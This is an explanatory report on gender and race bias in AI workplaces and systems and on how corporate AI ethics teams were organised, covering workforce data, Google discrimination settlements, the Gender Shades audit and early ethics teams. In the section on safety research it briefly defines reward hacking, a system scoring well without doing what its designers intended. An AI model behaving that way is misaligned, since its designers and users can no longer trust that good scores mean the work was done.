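# Gender and race bias in AI labs, and the history of their ethics teams

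## What an AI ethics team does and what independence would mean

An AI ethics team is a group that a company employs to study or reduce the social harm of its AI products. Many companies call this work responsible AI, a label that covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Others put it under governance or trust and safety. Google, Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta), Twitter and OpenAI all set up such teams from the mid-2010s onwards, and all five later reorganised, cut or dissolved at least some of them. Several researchers who led these teams left in public disputes with their employers over a paper or product, the treatment of women and Black employees, or, in a few cases, both.

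### Two senses of bias

"Bias" has two meanings in this history. An AI system is biased when it works worse for one group of people than for others, or puts that group at a disadvantage. A workplace is biased when the employer pays some employees less, promotes them less often or otherwise treats them worse because of their sex or race.

A case from Amazon shows how bias in AI systems and bias in the workplace can be connected. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had built an experimental tool to rank job applicants, trained on its past hiring. The tool marked down graduates of women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's". Engineers tried to make it treat those terms as neutral but could not be sure that this removed the bias, and the company abandoned the tool. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019) discusses this case alongside complaints about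 tech workplaces: a class action alleging that Microsoft had failed to take hundreds of harassment and discrimination complaints seriously, and accounts by Black employees at Facebook of aggressive treatment by campus security. It argues that the two kinds of bias are versions of one problem, because both harm the same groups and each reinforces the other.

The Amazon case supports part of that argument, because past hiring shaped the data and the data shaped the tool. It does not show that a more diverse group of engineers would have built a fairer tool, since any model trained on the same records would have learned the same preference. The make-up of a team more plausibly matters in testing, because someone whose face or voice a system misreads has a reason to check for that error.

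That is also one reason the same people so often raised both complaints. Timnit Gebru, a computer vision researcher who later helped lead an ethics team at Google, co-wrote an early audit of commercial face-analysis software. She also co-founded the group Black in AI, and has said that when she first attended the field's main conference, in 2016, she was one of six Black people among 8,500. Another reason is that both complaints go to the same managers. Two of the three people who wrote *Discriminating Systems* worked at Google and Microsoft when it came out.

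### What the teams do

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), one of several interview studies of ethics staff, draws on interviews with 26 people at eight companies. The interviewees' work included measuring the harms of products, advising product teams on how to reduce them, building software tools to help, internal auditing, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Some also wrote research papers. Job titles were a poor guide to what people did, since engineers ran research projects and researchers wrote software.

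Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives an idea of the scale of this work at one large company. A product goes to a "sensitive use" review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft handled more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, along with nearly 2,500 reviews of products and features that use generative AI. Its red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Staff also write documentation, such as model cards, which are short standard descriptions of what a model is for and where it performs badly. They give policy advice too, and analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the company's internal rules. These are the company's own figures for workload, and they don't show how many launches the reviews changed.

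### Fairness research and safety research

Ethics teams draw on two research communities that do not mix much. Fairness researchers study whether a system works worse for particular groups, such as women or Black people, or disadvantages them. Safety researchers study how to prevent severe harm from capable AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts how fairness and safety research became organised fields from the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use.

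Safety research and fairness research have very different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this worry into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Fairness research is part of AI ethics, which grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. AI ethics researchers tend to see a harmful system as the product of unequal institutions, while a safety researcher would look for a badly specified goal.

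Ethics and safety researchers tend to write about different topics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition came up almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics. The fields did share some concerns, such as weak governance and the need to explain how models reach their outputs. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-authorship links joined people from the same field, though 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that used the vocabulary of both.

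Critics of safety research hold that speculation about future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Critics of ethics research say that calls for "justice" give engineers little they can build. Inside a company, this dispute becomes a competition for headcount. But fairness and safety researchers are in much the same position with their employer, because both may produce results that make a product look bad.

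### Where a team sits

A team's ability to act on such a result depends a good deal on its reporting line, the chain of managers who set its budget, priorities and appraisals. A central team has its own staff and leader, separate from the groups that build products. Embedded staff work inside a product group, under the people whose products they examine. Many companies use both arrangements. Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI, "champions" inside the product groups, and above them a council of senior executives led by the company's president and its chief technology officer.

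In a research lab, an ethics team has expert colleagues and a culture of publishing. If the lab also builds the models, the team can see them early. Google gave that reason in 2024 when it moved responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, writing in *Building for our AI future* that the teams would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". The drawback is that the lab's leaders are also responsible for the success of those models. A lab that builds no products may have little say over when a product ships.

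Ethics staff inside a product group hear about plans first and have access to the code and usage data. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed valued this highly. One member of a team without a product of its own described having to "go out and find the products to work with". The disadvantage is that the manager who appraises embedded staff has a launch date to meet.

Legal and compliance departments have more influence, because a product manager who ignores a lawyer may expose the company to a fine. But they tend to reduce ethical questions to what the law requires. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff won arguments by appealing to regulation or product quality, and made little progress with concerns that fitted neither. Lawyers may also treat a damaging finding as confidential legal advice, which makes it harder to publish.

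A public policy department is an odd place for a team that tests models, because its main business is to argue the company's case to governments. It does have influence with senior executives, and it knows what governments are about to demand. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbying arm, and that some insiders feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by the newsletter Shopifreaks in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Google said that closer ties between its responsibility teams would help them shape safety across all its products. Both sides could be right, since a team can gain influence across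 a company while learning less about what one lab is building.

### Four powers

Institutional independence means that researchers have a protected ability to choose what they study, publish what they find, delay or change a product, and keep their jobs afterwards. Protection matters because if these abilities depend on a sympathetic manager, the next manager can take them away.

A company can grant its ethics team one power and withhold the rest. Researchers may choose their own topics but still have to pass publication review, the company's internal check of papers before submission to a journal or conference. They may publish freely about AI systems in general but have no say over the company's own products. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) recommended that companies create a power of veto at several levels. Companies' written commitments are usually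 looser. A submission in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which describes policies that match Microsoft's, contains a promise to pause development and deployment if the company finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". The promise binds the company but lets it decide what counts as sufficient, and it gives no particular researcher the right to stop development or deployment.

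Two other jobs help to show what an ordinary company researcher lacks.

| | Ordinary US employee | Tenured academic | Internal auditor who reports to a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Managers set priorities | Yes, within what funding and data allow | Yes, within a plan that the board approves |
| Publish the answer | Only with the company's approval | Yes | No, the findings go to the board |
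| Delay or change a product | Only if the company grants the power | No | Not directly, but the board can order it |
| Keep the job | The employer can usually dismiss without cause | The university must show cause or financial need | Some protection, since the board has a say in removing the head of audit |

Employment in every US state except Montana is "at will" by default, meaning that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. A contract can change this, and whistleblower law protects some reports of illegal conduct. Federal law also forbids dismissal because of race or sex, and retaliation against someone who complains of discrimination at work. A researcher who objects that the company underpays women is therefore protected, but one who objects that its product misrecognizes women's speech usually is not. If someone makes both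 complaints and then loses the job, the two sides can spend years disputing which complaint was the cause.

Tenure protects professors from dismissal, so they can publish whatever the evidence supports. But they normally see a product only after its release, through whatever access the company chooses to give.

The auditor is the more interesting comparison because auditors work inside the company. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains the role using the "three lines" scheme, which is common in banking. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for its risks. The second advises, monitors and challenges the first, which is roughly what an ethics team does. The third is internal audit, which is independent of senior management, checks the work of the other two, and reports directly to the board of directors. A board needs this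 because most of its members are part-time and otherwise depend on what executives choose to tell them. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also meet a board committee regularly, but meetings give a team less independence than a reporting line would if executives still set its budget.

Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture an internal audit team, and that the team is only as good as its members' ability to recognise bad practice. At the time, public information suggested that the companies building the most advanced models had no such team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the difficult choice of whom to hire as a balance between independence and the security of company secrets.

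### One finding, three reporting lines

Suppose a company is a week away from launching a telephone service that lets patients renew prescriptions by voice. The company requires that fewer than 5% of test calls fail. Of 1,000 test calls, 40 fail, which is 4%, so the service passes.

An ethics researcher then splits the calls by speaker. Fifteen of the 80 calls from speakers of African American English failed (19%), compared with 25 of the other 920 (2.7%). Because 80 calls is a small sample, the true failure rate for that group could be anywhere between about 12% and 29%. Even the bottom of that range is more than four times the rate for everyone else. A proper repair, with new recordings and retraining, would take six weeks.

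An embedded researcher reports the finding to the product manager. This is the fastest route, because the manager knows the system and could arrange that afternoon for a human operator to take over after one failed attempt. But the manager has also promised a launch date, and can say with some justification that 80 calls prove little and that the fix should wait for the next version. The researcher can keep arguing, but the manager writes the researcher's appraisal, and nobody more senior has to be told about the finding.

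A central ethics team at the research lab reports the finding first to the head of research, whose standing does not depend on this launch. The team can collect several hundred more calls over the weekend and settle the argument about sample size, but it cannot make the product group wait. If the product manager refuses, the dispute goes to an executive who oversees both groups and probably wants the launch as well. The team may publish a paper on the finding after publication review, some months after patients have started calling.

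The researcher's third route is to go in confidence to internal audit. The head of audit doesn't need to be an expert on speech to ask why the launch test had no limit for each group of speakers, which let an average hide a sevenfold difference, and can take that question to the chair of the board's audit committee. The directors can tell the chief executive to hold the launch. They can also accept the risk, at short notice and with little technical knowledge, but the minutes then record the decision under their names, and they are legally responsible for overseeing that risk. Either way, patients learn nothing because the audit report is confidential, and the researcher returns to the same team, still employed at will.

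## Who works in AI: women and racial minorities in the data

By most counts, women hold between a fifth and a third of AI jobs, depending on the jobs included. There is no comparable count for Black and Latino workers.

### Women

LinkedIn published the newest figures in August 2026. Its analysts counted hires from members' profiles and took pay from job advertisements, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*. Women made up 26% of people who started AI jobs in the United States in 2025, and half of those who started other jobs. The table breaks this down by job, with pay figures from Axios and Burleigh's (2026) *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*.

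| Job | Women's share of US hires, 2025 | Typical advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Director of AI | 26% | $300,000 |
| Head of AI | 20% | $236,000 |
| Member of technical staff | 18% | $223,000 to $245,000 |
| Data annotator | about 50% | $51,000 |
| All AI jobs | 26% | $177,000 |
| All other jobs | 50% | $80,000 |

Many AI labs give the title "member of technical staff" to both engineers and researchers, so the 18% is the closest of these figures to the make-up of the people who build the models. Data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from, earn less than a quarter as much. These pay differences are between jobs and don't show whether men and women in the same job earn the same.

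LinkedIn also found that women hold 13% of executive posts at AI companies across 27 countries. According to the journalist Josie Cox, this figure covers executive AI roles, and an "AI company" is one where at least a tenth of all jobs are explicitly AI-related. The figure presumably excludes heads of finance or personnel, so women's share of all executives at these companies may well be higher.

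Women are underrepresented even at entry level, where they hold 29% of the AI jobs at AI companies. After adjusting for country and type of role, LinkedIn estimated that women's share was about five percentage points lower at AI companies than at other firms, nearly ten points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs, and 15 points lower among top executives than in more junior posts. Slow promotion can explain only the gap between executives and junior staff.

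Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts people outside China with visible AI output, such as papers, datasets or models. Women were about 28% of this group in the United States in 2025. Their share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32% in Saudi Arabia, and it has barely changed in almost every country since 2010.

The often-quoted estimate that women make up 22% of AI professionals worldwide comes from *AI's Missing Link* (Pal, Lazzaroni and Mendoza, 2024). The paper is based on nearly 1.6 million AI professionals, identified by their skills and job titles in a commercial database of 659 million workers, and relies on estimates of gender from first names. Women held less than 14% of the senior executive roles in that group.

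One data series shows progress. Women's share of LinkedIn members who listed AI engineering skills on their profiles rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025, according to LinkedIn data in the World Economic Forum's *Can AI fix the gender gap in STEM?*. But anyone can add a skill to a profile after a short course, so more women may be learning to use AI tools while the share who publish research stays the same.

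The makeup of company boards is also important for ethics teams, since an internal auditor would report to the board. *More than 40% of AI startups in California* (Hinchliffe, 2025) describes a study of 140 well-funded private AI companies based in the state. Women held 15% of the board seats, and more than 40% of the boards had no women. Among companies that had raised over $100 million, women held 19% of the seats, and 32% of the boards had no women.

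### Race

Researchers can estimate someone's sex from a first name fairly accurately, but names predict race much less accurately. This is one reason large databases of work profiles have produced many figures on women but almost none on Black or Latino workers. Vargas-Solar (2025), in *Bridging the Divide*, describes the available workforce data as fragmented, incomplete and rarely broken down by race. Brown, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Attrition of Workers with Minoritized Identities on AI Teams*, found no accurate figures for AI teams either.

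For several years the best substitute was the yearly diversity reports that large technology companies chose to publish. In 2019 *Discriminating Systems* reported that Black workers made up 2.5% of Google's staff and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's. Brown and colleagues note that Facebook's figure was 4.4% by 2021. A discrimination complaint summarised by People of Color in Tech (2025) said that Black workers made up 4.4% of Google's staff and 3% of its leadership in 2021. Amazon's corporate staff was 7.2% Black and 7.5% Latino in 2020. Black people make up roughly 13% of the US population.

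These reports covered whole companies, including sales and personnel departments, and the makeup of an AI lab could be very different. *Discriminating Systems* reported that women were 10% of AI research staff at Google and 15% at Facebook, compared with about a third of each company's workforce. If the same held for race, the company-wide figures also overstated the labs' racial diversity.

By the end of 2025, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all stopped publishing diversity reports, so outsiders can no longer track even company-wide trends in workforce diversity at those three. Several companies also dropped their diversity targets during this period.

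### What people in the field report about their workplaces

*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of how employers treat the people they hire, which headcounts don't show. Volunteers from Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI and allied groups ran the survey. Between November 2023 and March 2024 it drew 1,260 respondents, of whom 796 gave complete answers. Slightly more than half worked or studied at universities and the rest worked in industry. The survey had up to 55 questions, most of them statements such as "My perspective is valued, even if it is different from others", with four possible answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

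Most respondents were fairly satisfied with their employers, but women gave more unfavourable answers than men, and people of other genders gave more than women. Nearly half of all respondents (384) had experienced microaggressions, meaning small slights or insults tied to a person's membership of a group. The share was higher among respondents with a disability or chronic condition (60 of 92, or 65%) and among those who were bisexual, gay or otherwise not straight (119 of 164, or 73%).

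Disabled respondents had some of the worst experiences. About 46% did not feel comfortable discussing physical or cognitive difficulties with their employer, and 41% were not confident that they could ask for accommodations without harming their career. They also thought about leaving over diversity and inclusion significantly more often than other respondents. Across the whole sample, 19% had such thoughts at least several times a year.

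The results on race are harder to interpret. Abdulsalam and colleagues counted white, East Asian and South Asian people as the majority in the field and everyone else as a minority. When they separated the answers by gender, they found differences by race, mainly among women. These differences didn't show in the overall figures, where minority respondents were 29% of those who reported microaggressions and 30% of the whole sample. This was because most of the white respondents were women, whose own bad experiences made the majority's results worse on average. Minority respondents also reported more often that colleagues took them for foreigners or criminals.

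The survey's recruitment is a serious weakness. The organisers found respondents largely through the mailing lists and events of affinity groups (associations for people from an under-represented group) and at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. As a result, 61% of respondents were women, nearly three times their share in Pal and colleagues' estimate for the field. People who join affinity groups may also notice discrimination more readily or have experienced more of it. The survey therefore doesn't show that half of all AI workers experience microaggressions.

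Comparisons between groups are safer, though they have problems too. The organisers tried to attract men with prize games and a draw for gift cards, and they suspect that some people took part mainly for the prizes. Only 23 of the 176 respondents who described microaggressions in detail were men. Most employers also had too few respondents to be scored separately. Google DeepMind (67 respondents), Google (42) and Apple (30) had enough, and none of the three differed significantly from other employers.

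The survey also has a gap in the other direction. It asked about a current job or one that ended within the past year, so it missed anyone who had left the field in disgust before that.

### Why people leave

Technology companies often attribute their lack of diversity to the "pipeline", the supply of qualified graduates. *Discriminating Systems* argued that decades of attention to the pipeline had changed little because it did not address the harassment, unequal pay and exclusion that drive people out after they are hired. If that is right, recruiting more women and Black graduates will not help much on its own.

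Brown and colleagues interviewed about 40 people on this question, including workers from minority groups on AI teams, managers of AI teams and diversity specialists. Several of the researchers worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups. The team found interviewees through the organisation's network and paid each $75. Eight interviewees were Black, 25 were women, and most worked in the United States.

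Partnership on AI's *After the Offer* reports that interviewees said they had left, or meant to leave, employers that did not support their careers or share their values. Some also linked their wish to leave to prejudice or discrimination. They described employers who placed little value on the content of their work. The teams where minority workers did well had diverse leaders, worked across disciplines and helped people advance.

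The study has no comparison group of white men who quit, so it can't show whether minority workers leave AI teams more often than white men do, or how much of any difference discrimination explains. The Kapor Center, an organisation that promotes diversity in the technology industry, did compare groups in an earlier survey of people who had left technology jobs. Brown and colleagues cite its finding that 30% of Black, Latina and Indigenous women said their employer had unfairly passed them over for promotion, a significantly higher share than among workers outside minority groups.

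The complaint about undervalued work is especially relevant to ethics teams, because women are more common in fairness research than in most of AI. In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) identified the 50 most prominent authors in natural language processing research for each of 15 search terms. Women were 34% of the authors for "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", and 18% for technical topics such as machine translation. Tint thinks both choice and exclusion contribute, because people affected by biased systems have more reason to study them, and other parts of the field may be less welcoming.

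Tint's sample covers prominent authors, many of them at universities. If company teams have a similar make-up, closing a fairness team of 50 would remove 17 women, while cutting 50 people from technical research would remove nine. A company that closed its fairness team purely to save money could therefore still make its AI staff more male.

### Discrimination claims

Google has agreed to settle three large class actions over pay and promotion since 2022. In the first, women alleged that the company hired them at lower levels than comparable men and paid them less. In October 2022, a California judge gave final approval to a $118 million settlement for more than 15,000 women, according to Lieff Cabraser (2022), one of the law firms that brought the case. The settlement averages less than $8,000 per woman before legal fees.

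In the second, *Curley v. Google*, filed in 2022, April Curley alleged that Google steered Black workers into lower-level jobs, paid them less and rated their work lower. Curley had joined the company in 2014 to recruit students from historically Black colleges. She also alleged that Google dismissed her in 2020 as she began preparing a report on racial bias. Newsday wrote that the case "echoed years of complaints from Black employees", including Timnit Gebru's.

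Google and the plaintiffs agreed to a $50 million settlement in 2025, and the court gave final approval in May 2026. The settlement covers more than 4,000 people. According to Ben Crump Law (2026), which represented the plaintiffs, they are Black employees in job levels 3 to 6 who worked in California or New York from late 2017 or early 2018, depending on the state, to the end of 2023. The settlement therefore excludes Google's most senior staff.

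Legal fees and costs could take up to $12.5 million, and the three class representatives could receive up to $50,000 each, according to Claim Depot's *Google $50M Racial Discrimination Class Action Settlement*. The rest would be about $9,300 a person if all 4,000 shared it equally. Actual payments will vary because each person's claim is assessed individually, with a law professor overseeing the process.

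The agreement also changes some of Google's practices for three years, according to Courthouse News' *Black Google workers one step closer to $50 million settlement* (2025). Google must check for unexplained racial differences before it sets annual salaries, investigate complaints about pay and job level, and show employees the pay range for their jobs. It also agreed to suspend mandatory arbitration, which keeps employment disputes out of court, but only until August 2026, three months after final approval.

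Google admitted no liability. In the notice to class members, which Open Class Actions reproduces, the company denies every allegation and maintains that it has always obeyed the law.

In the third case, Cantu, a former employee, alleged that Google put white and Asian staff in higher job levels than others who did the same work. Google agreed to pay $28 million, or $20.4 million after legal fees and other costs, according to Fidelity's *Google to pay $28 million to settle claims*. The class excluded Black employees at Google's request, and the company reached the *Curley* agreement with them in the same month.

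In August 2026, a former consultant was suing Google in federal court, alleging that the company fired him for reporting racial bias, according to Human Resources Director's *Ex-consultant sues Google, alleges it fired him for reporting racial bias* (2026).

Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and no court found in these class actions that Google had discriminated. The cases also were not specific to AI staff. The litigation records might contain better data, however. In *Curley*, both sides exchanged workforce records and hired experts to analyse pay, performance reviews and job levels by race. A trial would have made much of that analysis public, but the case settled, leaving the public with a settlement amount and two conflicting accounts.

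### Do more diverse teams build fairer systems?

Equal treatment at work needs no further justification, but advocates of diversity in AI often add the practical argument that a more varied team will build fairer systems. Pal and colleagues expect such teams to question existing practice and notice what is missing from the data, although they accept that hiring more women will not by itself fix a biased dataset. Brown and colleagues say that people with different backgrounds are less likely to fall into groupthink.

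The evidence usually offered that unrepresentative workforces produce poorer models is weak. Abdulsalam and colleagues, for instance, make this claim and cite face-analysis software that fails on darker-skinned women and language models that link certain jobs to one sex. Those examples show that an industry made up mostly of men has built biased systems. Testing whether a mixed team would have done better requires giving different people the same task and comparing the results.

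In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program to predict how well a person would do on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. About four fifths of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were more experienced freelancers. The programs made 8.2 million predictions in all, for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. To test directly for discrimination, the researchers also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex.

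The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data with a realistic selection problem, like that of an employer who has performance records only for the people it hired. The second received data without that problem. The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received both of these and a plain-language guide to correcting the selection problem. Within each group, the researchers also varied the engineers' rewards for good performance.

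Most of the bias in the predictions came from the flawed data. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to the rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate by making them less erratic, not less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

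The researchers found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers.

Diversity did have one benefit, because two men tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging their predictions helped less than averaging a man's with a woman's. If two predictions have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging would therefore remove 10% of the variance at an illustrative correlation of 0.8, and 30% at 0.4. But averaging cannot remove an error that both people share. If the data lead every engineer to underrate women by five points, the average will also underrate them by five points, so a mixed team may be more accurate without being any fairer.

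This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a woman given the same data as a man writes fairer code. The evidence on race is much weaker. Only about 5% of the engineers, some 20 people, were Black or Latino, or about five in each of the four groups. Even a large effect could go unnoticed in a sample that small.

The experiment also left out the decisions where a team's make-up seems most likely to matter. The engineers worked alone, on a problem someone else had chosen and with data someone else had collected. They had no chance to question whether a company should predict mathematics scores from job applications, or to test the program on people like themselves before its release.

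Later work on data labelling gives some support to this narrower argument. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues asked different groups of people to judge whether online comments were toxic. Black and LGBTQ raters judged comments about identity differently from raters in general. Such labels become training data, which is where Cowgill and colleagues found most of the bias. The choice of labellers can therefore affect how fair a system is, even if the sex of the engineer does not. But labelling, the job in LinkedIn's figures where women already get half the posts, is also the worst paid of those listed.

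## 2015 to 2019: how companies built ethics teams

### Why companies began to hire

In 2015 Google's photo app labelled a picture of two Black people "gorillas", and the company apologised. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users soon got it to repeat hateful messages, and Microsoft shut it down. According to IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, the company then had few internal processes for governing such technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay calling for safeguards about three months after the shutdown.

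Margaret Mitchell, a Microsoft researcher, was building an app that described photographs to blind people. One of her systems called a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person", and another captioned a fire at an oil depot "great view". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full time (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*).

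Meanwhile, fairness research was becoming a field that companies could hire from. Its main meeting was a yearly workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which began in 2014. Moritz Hardt, one of its founders, told Simonite that colleagues thought the subject silly because they believed algorithms, unlike people, weren't biased. By 2016 the workshop filled a hall at New York University, with staff of the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission in the audience. Microsoft and Google sponsored it that year. Companies that expected regulators to take up the subject had a reason to employ people who understood it.

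Google was nervous about the work from the start. Managers debated for months whether to release its first paper on fairness, which appeared in 2016. Mitchell's first paper there was about detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, a topic she chose partly because smiles are pleasant. She still had to attend several rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to discuss race and gender.

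### *Gender Shades*

The best-known fairness study of the period came from Joy Buolamwini, a master's student at MIT who had noticed that face-detection software worked less well on Black people. Gebru, then finishing a doctorate at Stanford, advised her on publishing the results. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial systems that classify a photographed face as "male" or "female".

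To compare error rates between groups, Buolamwini and Gebru needed photographs of enough people in each group, which existing test sets lacked. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one widely used set and 86% of another, and only 4.4% of the people in the first were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament.

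"Gender Shades" sorted its portraits by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each person's final type on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The three lighter types formed one group and the three darker types the other. Darker women made up 21% of the final set, darker men 25%, lighter women 23% and lighter men 30%.

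In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through systems from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The table's last column gives the results for darker-skinned women when researchers repeated the test in August 2018.

| System | All faces, 2017 | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
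| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Even the worst system was right 88% of the time overall. A customer who saw only the averages would not have known that darker-skinned women accounted for about a fifth of the portraits but between 61% and 72% of the errors.

One possible explanation was photograph quality, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were consistently good in quality and showed people of many skin types. Error rates were still between 24% and 36% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 1.6% for lighter-skinned men. The errors may have come from face shapes or hairstyles that were associated with darker skin and rare in the training data, rather than from skin colour itself.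 None of the companies described their training data.

The audit tested only how well systems guessed someone's sex, which is different from identifying a person, the task police use face recognition for. Its two labels also excluded transgender people whose identity fit neither. But the portraits were posed and mostly well lit, so the systems would probably have done worse on everyday photographs.

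Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the *New York Times* reported them. IBM released a new version of its system after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that all three companies had reduced their errors, most of all for darker women. It also tested two companies that weren't in the original audit, Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. Amazon's system misclassified 31% of darker women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter men.

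This is fairly good evidence that publicly naming a company made it act. If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate, Amazon should have done better. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their progress is unknown. The improvements may also be largely limited to this kind of test. IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the audit, but it counted only answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

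### Black in AI and a conference with sponsors

Gebru complained after counting six Black people at the field's main conference in 2016. The count also led her and Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist then at Cornell, to found Black in AI in 2017. The organisation has since spent more than $2 million helping over 400 people attend major conferences. (Black in AI gives the 2016 conference's attendance as 5,500, while Simonite gives 8,500.)

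Its first workshop took place in December 2017 alongside that year's main conference. In announcing the workshop, Microsoft (2017) gave the purpose of bringing more Black people into the field as "both diversity and data bias prevention", so the organisers treated bias at work and bias in AI systems as connected. The organising committee included researchers from Microsoft and Facebook.

The workshop also changed some careers. Inioluwa Deborah Raji was a young programmer at the start-up Clarifai, where she had helped build a filter for nudity and violence that wrongly flagged people of colour more often than others. She was starting to think AI was not for her when Gebru invited her to the workshop. Just over a year later, she was the lead author of the follow-up to *Gender Shades*. Jeff Dean and Samy Bengio, two leaders of the research group Google Brain, also came and suggested that Gebru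 join them.

In February 2018, the fairness workshop grew into a full conference, now known as FAccT. According to ACM FAccT, organizers expected over 450 people at the first one and accepted 17 papers, including *Gender Shades*. The conference's funders included Google, Facebook's research division and two foundations. For the 2019 conference, a sponsor could pay $75,000 for its logo at a lunch, up to eight free places and access to a list of attendees who had agreed to share their details. Under ACM FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, sponsors had no say over papers, speakers or committees, and companies could give only to a general fund.

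These rules stopped sponsors from buying a place in the programme, but did less to limit the companies' presence among the organisers. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) pointed out that technology companies paid the salaries of many of the people who ran the conference. *Gender Shades* shows that the conference would publish work that embarrassed large companies, but it was easier to publish than it looks, because neither Google nor Facebook had a product in the audit.

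### The first teams

| Team | Started | Place in the company | Formal power over products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft FATE | By 2017 | Research lab in New York | None |
| Microsoft Aether | 2016 or 2017 | Committee drawn from many departments | To advise senior leaders |
| Microsoft Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | Legal and external affairs | To set rules and review sensitive cases |
| Google Ethical AI | Late 2017 | Google Brain, a research group | None |
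| DeepMind Ethics & Society | October 2017 | Research unit inside DeepMind | None |
| Facebook Society and AI Lab | 2018 | Facebook's AI division | None |

**Microsoft** divided the work between researchers and reviewers. Its research group FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) included Kate Crawford, Hanna Wallach and Solon Barocas in 2018. In a job notice that year titled *FATE*, Microsoft Research promised that the group's postdoctoral researchers would "define their own research agenda".

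Gebru held one of those posts from the summer of 2017, and *Gender Shades* was a hard test of the promise. She had given her managers little notice that the audit included a Microsoft product. A product manager questioned her about it, but nothing else happened, and the lab put the *New York Times* article on its homepage. Simonite attributes this to the distance Microsoft kept between its research division and its business. However, Microsoft took more than four months after the article to release a corrected product, and FATE had no authority to withdraw the old one in the meantime.

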